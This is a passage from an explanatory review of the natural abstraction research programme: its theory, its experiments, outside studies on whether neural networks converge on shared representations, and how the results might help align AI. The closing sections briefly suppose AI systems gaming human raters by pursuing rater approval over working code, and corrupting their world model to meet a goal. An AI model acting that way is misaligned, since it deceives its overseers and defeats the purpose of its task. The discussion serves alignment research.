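*Natural abstractions* covers both theories along with factored space models, a related framework that Eisenstat developed with Scott Garrabrant and others. This framework concerns causality between levels of abstraction, which neither theory deals with. In the example of the towns, both theories identify the season as shared information, but neither could determine whether the season affects the weather.

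### Questions the mathematics leaves open

In *The Plan*, Wentworth describes natural latents as arguably the program's only rigorous foothold on the central problem so far. He reports that the main work shifted in 2025 to finding the next foothold, and lists several things the existing theory doesn't explain.

One open problem is representation. Natural latents identify which information a mind needs to pass from one part of the world to another, but put few constraints on how it should store that information. Temperature and pressure describe a gas as well as temperature and density do, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either pair. Condensation helps with dividing information into pieces, but it gives the clerk who writes "typical" the same score as the one who writes "dry".

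The theory also doesn't provide high-level laws. It might identify pressure, volume and temperature as the variables that belong in a gas law, but not how they relate. Wentworth wants general rules for what such laws look like and an efficient way to derive them from low-level behaviour.

He also wants a way to go from a summary back to the details, for example by generating a realistic arrangement of molecules for a small region of a gas at a given temperature. A natural latent makes distant regions independent, but each region still interacts with its immediate surroundings. Generating one region therefore requires a realistic boundary for it, and nobody in the research program knows how to generate that boundary either.

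The remaining question is why so many technical diagrams have the same form. Circuit diagrams, dependency graphs and many others consist of components joined by lines, a form mathematicians call a string diagram. Wentworth asks whether every natural high-level description can take this form and, if so, whether someone can prove it. A reader proposed that these diagrams are common because people can keep track of only a few interacting causes at a time. Nobody draws a diagram to explain why methanol freezes at −98°C rather than −96°C, because it would need too many arrows for anyone to follow. If so, the popularity of these diagrams is evidence about human minds, and a machine with a larger working memory might have little use for them.

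## The program's own experiments

The 2021 plan called for three kinds of experiment, to test abstractability, human-compatibility and convergence. Wentworth's random linear network was a toy version of the abstractability test. He and his collaborators have since looked for natural abstractions in simulated objects, a cellular automaton, clusters of particles, fluids and image generators. Most of these attempts failed or stopped early, and he published few details about them.

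### Simulated objects and the Game of Life

Wentworth proposed an experiment for volunteers to run. They would simulate ordinary objects, each made of many small elements, and calculate how much a slight change in any element's initial position or velocity would alter every element's final position and velocity. These sensitivities form a large table called a Jacobian, which a computer can break into independent patterns, as Wentworth had done with the covariances in the linear network. He predicted that each strong pattern would involve the elements of a single object. If he was right, a computer could take a simulation of a piece of cloth and a lump of jelly, for example, and identify the cloth's elements from the physics alone. The experiment would have tested human-compatibility as well as abstractability.

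Wentworth ruled out purely rigid objects, because the method would obviously work on them, and recommended soft objects or waves with enough damping to prevent chaos. A volunteer began with five particles, joined by springs into a group of three and a group of two, and later simulated hundreds of particles for more than 1,000 steps. In the larger simulations, the numbers in the Jacobian grew very large. Wentworth had warned that this would probably mean chaos, but the objects as a whole were very stable. He suspected the chaos was microscopic, but neither had confirmed the cause when their discussion ended.

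If he was right, the method failed in the situation the hypothesis is about, since a gas is also stable as a whole and chaotic in detail. A useful algorithm has to find the stable quantities even when others are unstable.

Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead, was another simple test environment. At every step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. The rules are defined only for individual cells, but people who watch the grid soon learn to recognise larger objects, such as the glider, a group of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. A program that picked out gliders without being given a description of them would have been good evidence for human-compatibility.

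Wentworth's *The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) reports that he and Jeffery Andrade both tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, "which basically did not work". It doesn't describe their methods or the patterns they hoped to find, so the failure is weak evidence against the hypothesis. A poor algorithm would have failed even if gliders are natural abstractions. One obvious difficulty is that each cell is either alive or dead, so there is no Jacobian to calculate.

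Wentworth hoped to have efficient algorithms for computing abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022, but he still didn't have them at the end of the year.

### The handwritten-digit network

*The Plan − 2022 Update* also reports that Wentworth's attempt to calculate abstractions inside an image-generating neural network "worked quite well". He later explained that it was a small network trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. He called the abstractions "local" in a certain sense, which he didn't define. He had not written up this experiment either.

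Two years later a reader asked how this result compared with the program's more recent and disappointing work on image generators. Wentworth answered that the two had gone about equally well, but that he had set a much higher bar the second time. With the digits in 2022, he had been content to move anything in the picture in any natural way, while in the later work he wanted to be able to move one person's head.

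This experiment is also hard to match to the 2021 plan. The plan's convergence experiment required an environment with known abstractions, but nobody had independently calculated the abstractions in a set of handwritten digits, so Wentworth had nothing to compare the network's with. A person's judgment of whether an edited 7 still looks like a 7 provides some evidence of human-compatibility, but results from one network can't show that different kinds of mind converge.

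Wentworth did little more experimental work that year. Running an experiment and exploring the results took him a couple of weeks at most, but each advance in theory took much longer, so he was soon waiting for better theory again. He next planned to build a program based on the exponential-family form he had proposed for abstractions, but within a few months he came to doubt that form.

### Gravity between two clusters

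The program's best-documented test since 2021 is *A quick-and-dirty test for relatively-low-dimensional interaction in an example system* (Wentworth, 2023), a short experiment with published code. Wentworth asked how much information about one cluster of particles is needed to determine its gravitational effect on another. The code places 500 particles at random in a cube and 450 points in a second cube of the same size, two side-lengths away along each axis. It then calculates how a small movement of any particle would change the gravitational potential at each point.

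The particles have 1,500 coordinates between them, but at most 450 independent combinations of those coordinates could matter, because there are only 450 potentials to predict. Wentworth broke the table of responses into patterns and found that their strengths fell in steps. A handful of patterns gave a precision of roughly 14%, and adding a few more made little difference until there were enough to reach the next step. After about 120 patterns, the remainder was too small to distinguish from the computer's rounding errors.

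Classical physics predicts a staircase of this kind. From a distance, a cluster acts mainly through its total mass and its centre of mass. Three numbers locate the centre of mass, five more describe the cluster's overall shape, and the next seven add finer detail, with each group mattering much less than the one before. The first ten groups contain 120 numbers, which matches Wentworth's count. He noted that the fast multipole method, a standard algorithm for these calculations, already uses a similar small summary, although nobody had shown that it was the smallest possible.

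The test therefore recovered a known answer, which is a sensible way to check a method, and it used a real physical law, whereas the linear network had random weights. It shows that a compact summary is enough when two clusters are moderately far apart, and that the size of the summary depends on the precision required. But the particles never move. Wentworth said the method would probably fail on discrete systems and chaotic ones, and that chaos probably produces much of the abstraction in the real world. The Game of Life is discrete and the box of gas is chaotic, so the method would probably fail on the program's two most natural test cases.

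### The image editor

Natural latents changed the program's priorities at the end of 2023. Wentworth and Lorell believed that the new definition had basically solved the problem of approximation, and that the next task was to make the mathematics useful on real systems, which they called crossing the theory-practice gap. They wanted to build a product because users would quickly let them know whether the theory worked, and they could then improve it.

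Wentworth and Lorell chose an image editor. They planned to take a standard image-generating network, find natural latents among its internal variables and let the user change them. Other tools already edited pictures by changing a network's internal variables, but the two hoped that natural latents would match human concepts more closely than the variables those tools used, so that an edit would feel like changing a thing in the scene. The position of a person's head, for example, affects the face, the hair and the shadow on the wall, and an observer can estimate it from any of them. If the network contains a single latent for that position, changing it should move all three together.

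They expected that crossing the gap would normally take many rounds of trial and error, even for a theory that was basically correct. To save time, they tried what they called a speedrun, taking the easiest and crudest option at every step. This had a small chance of working, and if it didn't, they expected to learn something from the failure.

The project took three to four months, and the editor didn't work very well. Wentworth and Lorell also learned very little from it, which they considered the more serious failure, and by the end of 2024 they regarded the project as a major mistake. They have not published a detailed account of what went wrong. The strategy may explain why they learned so little. When every step of a method is a rough shortcut, a bad result could come from any of the shortcuts, from the network or from the theory, and the result doesn't show which.

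A working editor would have been evidence for human-compatibility, since ordinary users would have recognised the things they were editing. It would have been weaker evidence for convergence because the generator, like the digit network, had learned from pictures whose abstractions nobody had calculated beforehand.

Goodfire, an interpretability company, has since released a tool of this general type. Its *Painting with concepts using diffusion model latents* introduces Paint With Ember, which lets users create and edit images by directly changing an image generator's internal activity. Goodfire finds concepts in that activity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. The release shows that people can edit pictures through a network's internal concepts without any theory of natural latents. It is still unknown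 whether natural latents would give better control, because Wentworth and Lorell's editor never worked well enough for a comparison.

They wanted to move one head, which was ambitious for such tools. Diffusion models, a common type of image generator, start from random noise and remove it in many steps. Changing sparse features in the early steps can confine an object to one quarter of the picture, but the same kind of change later on alters only the style, and in the final steps it alters only small details of texture. An editor therefore has to find the right step as well as the right variable.

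### Fluids and a second image project

In 2024 Wentworth and Lorell spent several weeks trying to apply natural latents to fluid mechanics. A simulation of air flowing over a wing must handle swirls of many sizes, and following the smallest ones everywhere takes too much computing power. Engineers therefore choose by hand the summary statistics that represent the small swirls, and write separate code for each scale. A good theory of abstraction should be able to find those statistics automatically. Wentworth thought the ideal version would make all existing fluid simulators obsolete.

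By the end of the year this work had produced nothing notable, although fluids suit the 2021 plan better than pictures do. The laws of small-scale fluid motion are known, engineers have already found useful summaries by trial and error, and anyone can measure whether a new summary gives a more accurate forecast for the same amount of computing. Success would have delivered the practical algorithm that the plan called for as its first step, along with a test of abstractability. But turbulent fluids are also chaotic, so the project faced the same obstacle that had stopped the linear method in 2021.

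At the end of 2024 the two researchers were working on another project with an image generator. Wentworth said they might write about it later. The 2025 edition of *The Plan* doesn't mention the project, and the program's main results of 2026 were mathematical.

One reader asked why the program didn't turn to artificial life or computational biology, where researchers already study how organised structures arise from simple parts. The reader added that Wentworth used to advise his trainees to collect facts from real examples first, because that is faster than running experiments. Wentworth agreed that systems biology is one of the main fields where his tools should eventually apply. But he thought artificial life consisted mostly of attractive simulations with hardly any general theory, so its researchers had no experience of putting theory into practice. That fairly answers the claim that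 these fields had already done so, but their simulations could still have served as test environments, which the 2021 plan needed more than additional theory.

### Images or language

Most interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, work on language models. Wentworth thinks they should mostly study image models instead, as his program does. Several of them disputed this with him in late 2024.

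He is interested in a network mainly as a source of information about the patterns in its environment, and he wants data that are as close to the physical world as possible. He argues that text is already a high-level description of the world, so a researcher who finds a statistical relationship between the words "human" and "dog" inside a language model needs a further, complicated argument to conclude anything about actual humans and dogs. In an image generator, the researcher first has to work out how simpler patterns make up a dog, which is itself worth knowing. A relationship between the dog and the person in the picture, such as where they tend to stand, is then fairly direct evidence about real dogs and people.

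The natural abstraction hypothesis provides another reason to avoid text. People write text using human concepts, so a language model with a concept of "dog" may have copied it from them. An image model has to find more of the structure on its own. Photographs only reduce this problem, because people choose what to photograph and many image generators also learn from captions.

One researcher replied that the choice of data hardly matters for the questions interpretability can answer today. Those questions concern how networks in general work, such as when they divide into modules and how they correct internal errors. The answers are presumably much the same for images and text, since both reflect the structure of the world. Nobody can yet look inside an AI and determine whether it will kill people. Wentworth answered that this was the problem. Researchers can describe structures inside a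 network but can't connect them to things in the world, and he blamed the focus on language models for making that connection seem so distant.

The two were partly arguing about different projects. A researcher studying how networks compute can reasonably use any convenient network, but finding out whether a network has the concept "tree" requires an account of what in the world counts as a tree, which is easier to give with images.

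Another objection was that images are messy. A picture is a grid of coloured dots that records a three-dimensional scene from one angle and in one light, and people have to convert the dots into an idea, such as a chair, before they can do anything useful with them. Text comes with that conversion already done. Wentworth replied that the conversion may be the most important thing to understand, because it connects a network's variables to objects in the environment. Another participant added that the simplest and most robust human concepts are nouns. A language model receives many of these ready-made, since its input is already divided into words and pieces of words, so finding them inside it reveals little.

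The strongest practical argument for using language models was that they are larger and more capable. One participant reported that interpretability techniques often work better on such models, perhaps because their internal concepts are better organised. Another leaned toward the opposite view. A third said that interpretability works best on models of intermediate capability, because those weaker than GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, are too primitive to think in a humanlike way, while very large ones can hold an enormous number of finely divided features. If very small models are unrepresentative, the digit network was a poor place to look for human concepts, and its results may not apply to larger image models. One reader suggested that Wentworth and Lorell try their ideas on an absurdly oversized image model, although another noted that they might not have the money.

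A reader was also concerned that most of the difficulty lay in getting any good results for deep learning at all, in which case further theorems about other systems would not be much progress. Wentworth said he worried more that discoveries about today's networks would be irrelevant to tomorrow's. For example, if a future language model works by simulating a society of people who talk to one another, the connection between its words and their effects on the world will be quite different from what it is in a simple text predictor. He thought evidence from ordinary physical systems was more likely to stay relevant. This is a good reason to study gases and fluids, but the worry applies as much to today's image generators as to today's language models.

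### Using networks to find the abstractions

The 2025 edition of *The Plan* returns to networks for a different purpose. It divides the work into a "territory-first" approach, which means looking for the physical properties that make an abstraction natural, and a "mind-first" approach. In the mind-first approach, researchers would train a network on images or video of real physical systems, work out what it represents and in what form, and repeat this with other architectures and data. They would then look for what the networks have in common.

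This resembles the 2021 convergence experiment with the logic reversed. Researchers would examine networks to learn what the abstractions are, whereas in the original design they would know the abstractions in advance and test whether a network had learned them. Wentworth hopes to discover how structure in the environment becomes structure in a network without first needing to know what that structure is. Nobody would have to compute the abstractions beforehand, which is the step that has blocked the program since 2021. But the experiment can no longer fail in quite the same way, because if agreement between networks defines a natural abstraction, finding agreement doesn't confirm that the abstraction came from the world.

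Similar networks might agree for reasons specific to those networks. The update recommends starting the mind-first approach with singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how the set of good solutions available to a network shapes what it learns. A reader objected that the basic version of this theory describes a learner that can consider every possible setting of the network at once, whereas real training makes a long series of small adjustments. The reader estimated that if a solution has 1,000 internal parts and none of them helps until all are in place, training would need a number of steps proportional to e^(1000c), where c depends on the training method. If the network can learn the solution in useful pieces of no more than 50 parts, the estimate falls to about e^(50c).

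The reader had not proved or tested these estimates, but the general point matters for the experiment. Networks that learn by small adjustments may all acquire one concept because it can be learned in easy stages, and all miss another that would be just as useful. Comparing architectures wouldn't reveal this if they all learned the same way. Wentworth describes the mind-first approach as much less developed than the other, and the update reports no experiments of this kind.

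### Which of the promised experiments have been run

The program has published toy versions of the abstractability experiment and no completed version of the other two.

| Experiment promised in 2021 | Closest attempts | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractability: measure the summary in a realistic simulation | Random linear network and gravity between two clusters, both with small summaries | A realistic system that changes over time and has noise or chaos |
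| Human-compatibility: check whether people recognise the summary | Game of Life, which failed, and the spring simulations, which gave no result | A simulation whose summaries someone has computed and compared with human concepts |
| Convergence: look for known abstractions in trained systems | Digit network, with modest success, and the image editor, which worked poorly | An environment with known abstractions, and several kinds of system trained on it |

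The main reason is that all three experiments depend on the practical algorithm that *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* put first. Wentworth has an algorithm for linear systems and a rough check for smooth, non-chaotic ones, but he has not published an algorithm that works on a gas, a fluid or the Game of Life. The failures so far mostly reflect the lack of such an algorithm, so they count against the program's progress much more than against the hypothesis.

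Researchers might be able to run a limited convergence experiment without waiting for a general algorithm, because physicists already know the important summaries of some simple systems. Outside the program, Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2025) trained a network similar to a transformer, the design behind most language models, to simulate a system of particles. Information passes between the particles through the network's attention heads, the components that let one part of the input influence another, and identifiable structures emerged in those heads during training. The researchers wanted to understand how such structures form and how best to detect them. To adapt a study like this into the experiment Wentworth described, researchers would choose a system with a known summary, such as the centre of mass of a distant cluster, train several different kinds of network on it, and check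 whether each one learned to calculate that summary.

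## Evidence from other groups on whether minds converge

Since 2024, several groups outside the program have compared independently trained networks to see whether they represent the world in similar ways. Their results mainly concern convergence, the claim that different kinds of mind learn the same summaries. Most of these studies compare how networks arrange a collection of pictures or texts. None of them tests for natural latents, because none checks whether anything inside the networks satisfies mediation and redundancy.

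### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposed that networks with different training data and objectives are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are the shadows, and a network that learns enough from either should recover the same world behind them.

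A network turns each input into an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that serve as the input's coordinates. The coordinates from two networks can't be compared directly because each network has its own axes, so Huh and colleagues compared which inputs each network placed close together. For each input, they listed its ten nearest neighbours in each network and calculated the fraction that appeared in both lists. The similarity score is the average of these fractions over all inputs, and runs from 0 to 1. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model pictures from Wikipedia articles and the language model the captions.

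Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a wide range of visual tasks resembled one another, while weak models differed both from the strong ones and from each other. Language models that were better at predicting text also agreed more with vision models. The highest score between vision and language was only 0.16, which is above the 0.01 expected by chance with about 1,000 pictures but far from complete agreement. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a sign of major differences. More detailed captions raised the scores, so part of the gap probably reflects what captions leave out.

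They suggested three causes of convergence: few representations work well for many tasks at once, larger networks are more likely to find the best one, and training favours simple solutions. They also proved that, in an idealised world, networks that learn which observations tend to occur together will all arrive at the same similarities between events. This is roughly the kind of theorem the 2021 plan called for, since it states what a class of learners will learn in a class of environments. However, the learners share a full table of similarities, which need not be a small summary. The proof also assumes that every observation contains complete information about the event behind it, which is not true of a caption.

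### Corrected and enlarged comparisons

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger networks can look more alike for reasons unrelated to what they have learned. When embeddings have many dimensions and the sample is small, several standard measures give high similarity scores even to unrelated sets of points. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Deeper networks have more pairs of layers, so they are more likely to get a high score by luck.

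To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeated the entire comparison, including the search for the best layers. They counted only similarity above what 95% of such shuffles would produce. In 204 pairs of vision and language models, this greatly weakened the trend in measures that compare the whole arrangement of points. For one common measure, the correlation between similarity and language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. More capable language models matched vision models more closely in which items were neighbours, but not in the distances between items. Gröger and colleagues named this weaker claim the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's student.

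Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, questioned even the agreement about neighbours. In a collection of 1,024 pictures, a picture's ten nearest neighbours may have little in common with it beyond a broad category. With millions of pictures to choose from, a vision model can match a photograph of a car with another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption with one about the same make of car. The two models then disagree about which neighbour is nearest, though both choices are sensible.

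When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million, the agreement score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Two vision models or two language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. The score of 0.008 is thousands of times higher than chance, and agreement about the closest 1% of items hardly changed. So vision and language models share broad categories but arrange the members of each category differently.

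Better captions did not remove the difference. The researchers used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words, but agreement stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. They also tested 55 language models and found that recent ones no longer moved closer to vision models as they improved at reasoning, though they still did so to some extent as they improved at predicting text.

These results are a serious problem for the claim that vision and language models are approaching one representation, but less of one for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because an abstraction is supposed to drop detail. Two minds could share the concept of a car and still disagree about which cars are most alike. But researchers in the program have never predicted how detailed the agreement should be, so broad agreement isn't a successful prediction either.

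In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (September 2026), You, Jang and colleagues argued that the agreement about neighbours extends to the whole arrangement of items. They connected all 1,024 items in each network using the set of links with the shortest total length (a minimum spanning tree), then counted the links that two networks shared. This overlap also rose with model size, and its rank correlation with the nearest-neighbour score across the same 204 pairs was 0.97. The agreement weakened sharply when they gave less weight to shared links whose lengths differed. At a setting where a 1% difference in length cuts a link's weight to 37%, less than 6% of the original score remained, and the trend with model size became flatter.

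The finding about distances supports Gröger and colleagues. The claim about global structure is less convincing, because a minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour. These make up at least half of the tree's links, so the new measure was bound to resemble the old one. The dispute is also partly about how much similarity should count as convergence. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) ranks the competing criteria by strength and examines which training conditions reliably produce agreement under each one.

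### Translation without a dictionary

The strongest evidence of convergence comes from text models. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a program that translates one model's embeddings into another's without any examples of the same text embedded by both. It works a little like matching two unlabelled maps of the same coastline by their shape.

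They embedded a million short passages with one model and a different million with the other, all from a collection of questions and answers based on Wikipedia. Their translator converts both sets of embeddings into a shared space and back out again. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and the translator learns to produce embeddings that the second network can't distinguish. The translator is also trained to return an embedding to its starting point after translating it into the other model's space and back, and to preserve the relationships between embeddings.

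The researchers then translated embeddings of new passages and looked for the correct match among 8,192 candidates. Across 20 combinations of five models, the correct match ranked first between 82% and 100% of the time. Three of the models were built on the same underlying network, and their embeddings could mostly be matched without translation. The results for models built on different networks are therefore more impressive. For one such pair, translation raised the success rate from 0% to 99%.

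Performance was worse on less familiar material. For medical records, the success rate between models built on different networks ranged from 1% to 60%. With CLIP, a model trained on pictures and text, it ranged from 0% to 72%. Training was also unstable, so the researchers ran it several times and kept the best result.

The translation theorem guarantees only that a translation exists. Jha and colleagues found one in practice, which is good evidence of convergence among text models. Their result doesn't test the theorem, because they translated whole embeddings without identifying any natural latents. Their conjecture covers only networks with the same objective and type of data, so it has little bearing on very different minds.

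### Networks and brains

Comparisons with brains provide evidence about human-compatibility, the claim that the shared summaries are the ones people use. Huh and colleagues review several such comparisons. Both artificial and biological vision systems begin by detecting edges at particular angles. Networks trained on visual tasks develop internal activity similar to that of the brain's visual system. Their measures of how alike two pictures are also tend to match people's judgments, even when the networks were not trained to imitate human perception.

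*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) proposes a more direct test. If scale and better performance push networks towards a true model of reality, and brains already have such a model, the same factors should make networks more like brains.

Even a positive result would have a simpler explanation, since engineers train networks to do many of the things that evolution shaped human vision to do, such as recognising objects. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this and cite work showing that a network's similarity to the brain depends heavily on its training data. These studies also measure similarity between patterns of activity, so a network could match the brain's responses to pictures of dogs and wolves fairly well without placing the boundary between the two where people do.

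### Networks trained on planetary orbits

In physics, researchers know in advance which summaries a network ought to find. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers wanted to know whether it had learned Newton's law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies depends on their masses and the distance between them.

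They trained the network further on examples of the correct force, had it predict the force in new solar systems, and searched for the formula that best described its answers. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, all wrong, and some didn't include distance. When they applied the same procedure to a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, it recovered Newton's law every time.

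They found something similar in networks trained on the board game Othello. The networks' reconstructions of the board were often wrong, but the legal moves on an incorrect board were frequently the same as on the real one. The networks had kept the information needed to choose a legal next move and lost some of the rest.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin an unrelated label, so the network had to learn which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used ordinary coordinates instead and added noise during training to stop small errors from building up. They then varied how many past positions the network could see.

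The table shows how accurately they could read two kinds of quantity from the network's internal activity, where 1 is perfect. One is the gravitational force at each moment, as in Newton's theory. The other is the size and shape of the elliptical orbit, which Johannes Kepler described before Newton.

| Past positions visible | Force | Ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

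The network learned a different summary of the same world depending on how much of the past it was given. Liu and colleagues regard the Newtonian summary as deeper, although the network given more of the past made better predictions.

The ellipse fits the definition of a natural latent better than the force does. Either of two widely separated stretches of one orbit is enough to work out the ellipse, so the ellipse satisfies redundancy. Together with the planet's timing, it accounts for everything the two stretches have in common. The force can't play this role because it changes from moment to moment. The network with the longer view had therefore learned most of what would count as natural under the theory, though neither group carried out this analysis.

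These experiments are the closest anyone outside the program has come to the convergence test planned in 2021, because the researchers knew the right summaries and looked for them inside trained networks. But Liu and colleagues used one type of network and could find only the quantities they searched for. They also showed that the force could be read from the network, but not whether the network would use it in a new task, which Vafa and colleagues had tested.

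### Could shared data explain the agreement?

Most of the networks in these studies were trained on text and photographs that people made, so they may have agreed because they copied human concepts. If so, their agreement is not independent evidence that the world itself leads learners to those concepts. Koepke and colleagues' results fit this explanation well, since networks trained on the same type of data agreed much more than networks trained on different types.

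Research on scientific models provides the best reply to the objection that networks agree because they imitate human concepts. *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models* (2025) compares networks trained on data about molecules, materials and proteins. The networks differ in design, task and input format, but the better ones have more similar representations. That explanation is harder to defend here because nobody writes captions for these data, and the structure of a molecule doesn't depend on human vocabulary.

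Scientific data still carries some human influence, because scientists choose which molecules to study and which properties to measure. The instruments and simulations that produce the data also work at particular scales. A wide mixture of such data would give a fuller picture of the world as people measure it, but networks could still agree partly because of those choices. Simulated environments like those proposed in 2021 would be a cleaner test, since researchers could vary the data and the type of network separately.

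### Does similar geometry mean the same concepts?

A high similarity score shows that two networks arrange inputs in similar ways, but it doesn't establish what their internal states represent. Philosophers call one version of this difficulty the disjunction problem. If a state responds to dogs and to some foxes seen at dusk, it might represent dogs and sometimes respond in error, or it might correctly represent "dogs or foxes at dusk". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the similarity measures used to support the Platonic hypothesis can't settle such cases and recommends studying how systems use their representations in tasks.

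*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that embeddings from different kinds of data align but rejects the Platonic explanation. Huh and colleagues describe reality as a probability distribution over events, and the paper objects that such a distribution isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. This objection is partly about wording, since networks could still converge on a shared model of that distribution. But it separates the observation that networks resemble one another from the claim that they do so because they are right about the world.

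The translation experiments offer a partial answer, because the translated embeddings keep some of their meaning. Jha and colleagues used them to infer the topics of tweets and the conditions mentioned in medical records, including some conditions that never appeared in the translator's training data. For some pairs of models, they also recovered at least some information from up to 80% of a small sample of emails. This would not be possible if the two networks' embeddings had similar shapes but unrelated meanings.

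Even so, a translated embedding mixes everything a network has encoded about a text. The experiments don't show that both networks have a separate variable for a particular disease, or that they would classify borderline cases the same way. Researchers could use the uniqueness of natural latents to make the question more precise, but they would first have to specify the parts of the world involved and measure the mediation and redundancy errors of the networks' internal variables.

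### Does the best summary depend on the observer?

*Abstractions are not Natural*, a post that Wentworth replied to, argues that shared concepts come mostly from similarities between minds. A system with a black-and-white camera won't form the concept of blue, and one with unlimited memory can use a lookup table and needs no concepts.

An agent's goals also affect which concepts it needs. The post describes a grid of 36 black and white squares in which an agent can change the colour of any square. One agent earns points for making the top half black and the bottom half white, and another for making the border white and the centre black. Both see the same grid and have the same limited memory, but the first needs the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", while the second needs "border" and "centre". If the hypothesis applies only to minds with similar senses, surroundings, limits and goals,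 it comes close to the trivial claim that identical minds have identical concepts.

Wentworth accepted only one of these restrictions, that the minds must interact with mostly the same environment. He expects capable minds to overcome differences in their senses. People can't see infrared light or radio waves, for example, but developed concepts of both once these became useful. He also said that one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis would be to find that systems with different goals and constraints don't converge, provided that their goals reward fairly general abilities and the systems actually acquire them. A system could in principle manage without natural abstractions, but he expects it to need vastly more computation or data.

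On this view, the two agents in the grid are too specialised to be a counterexample. Another reader suggested putting them on the same board, where each would have to predict the other's actions. Each would then have a reason to learn the other's concepts as well as its own.

Wentworth's condition is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Supporters could dismiss the network that failed to learn Newton's law as too narrow, and could say the same of almost any other system that failed to converge. To prevent this, researchers would need to agree on a measure of general ability before running experiments.

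In his reply, he also makes a more distinctive prediction. He expects each environment to have a discrete set of natural abstractions, from which less capable minds use different selections. If he is right, researchers should not find agents whose concepts vary smoothly from one to the next. The orbit experiments slightly support this. As Liu and colleagues increased the number of visible positions, they saw what they describe as a phase transition from the Newtonian summary to the Keplerian one, although each summary remained partly readable throughout. Similarity scores can't test the prediction, because they measure how much two networks agree overall rather than whether their concepts come from a limited set. To test it directly, researchers could train many capable agents with different goals in one environment, then check whether their concepts fall into a few distinct groups.

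## Would shared concepts be enough to align an AI?

Even if capable minds all drew on one limited set of concepts, an engineer would need several other things to be true before that helped to align an AI. The program's intended use of its results, which Wentworth explains most fully in *The Plan − 2023 Version* (2023), depends on five premises:

1. People and capable AI systems share many high-level concepts.
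2. Researchers can find a particular concept inside a network and translate it reliably into human terms.
3. The shared concepts include, or can express, a goal that would be safe to give a powerful AI, such as human values or corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction).
4. The AI has a general process for finding plans, and researchers can point that process at the chosen goal.
5. The goal keeps its meaning, and the AI keeps pursuing it, as the AI learns and becomes more capable.

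The program's results mostly concern whether concepts are shared, and even on that question, the translation theorem doesn't give a way to find a translation in a real network. Nobody has shown that human values or corrigibility are natural latents. The theory also doesn't address whether an AI will have a general planning process.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth proposed retargeting in August 2022, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. Many alignment proposals at the time combined a complicated training scheme with the hope that researchers would have good tools for reading a network's internals. He argued that with good enough tools, researchers could skip the training scheme. They would find the AI's concept of the goal they wanted and the process that searches for plans, then rewrite that process's input so that it searched for plans to achieve the goal.

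Alignment researchers often distinguish between outer alignment, which means choosing a goal that would be good for a powerful AI to pursue, and inner alignment, which means ensuring that the trained system pursues it. Retargeting would solve the inner problem, because engineers would set the goal directly, but the outer problem would remain. Wentworth still considered this progress, because he thought most proposals only moved the hard part from one component to another.

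If concepts are shared, developers might be able to align an AI simply by rewarding good behaviour, fixing problems as they appear, and hoping that training settles on the right concept as the goal. Wentworth gives this "alignment by default" roughly a 10% chance of working. He expects the AI to have the right concepts but doesn't trust the rewards to select the right one, because human raters make predictable mistakes. For example, if raters consistently overlook a certain kind of bug, "code that raters approve of" predicts their scores better than "code that works", so an AI could understand both concepts perfectly and still learn to pursue the first.

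Retargeting avoids that problem only if researchers can tell the two concepts apart inside the network. Wentworth's baseline is ROME, which edits a network by finding simple components in its weights that seem to correspond to a particular fact, then adjusting them. He says that such edits aren't very robust and that the components respond to several unrelated things. He thinks this happens because researchers decide in advance what the units of representation are, such as single neurons, instead of discovering them. He hopes for a "grand theorem" showing that certain structures in any trained system come to match natural abstractions in its environment. With that theorem, researchers would know which structures to look for, but no one in the program has proved it.

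The concept must also refer to something outside the AI. A person who plants a tree wants the tree to be healthy, and wouldn't be satisfied with merely believing that it was. If an AI's goal referred only to a variable in its model of the world, the AI could achieve the goal by corrupting the model.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, pointed out in the discussion under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that retargeting gains nothing from weak interpretability tools, but other schemes can benefit from them. In debate, for example, two AIs argue in front of a human judge, and one could warn the judge that the other's active neurons suggest it is thinking about making pathogens. That requires only a rough reading of a few neurons, while retargeting requires an accurate reading of the goal and the search process.

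### Which goals can an AI's concepts express?

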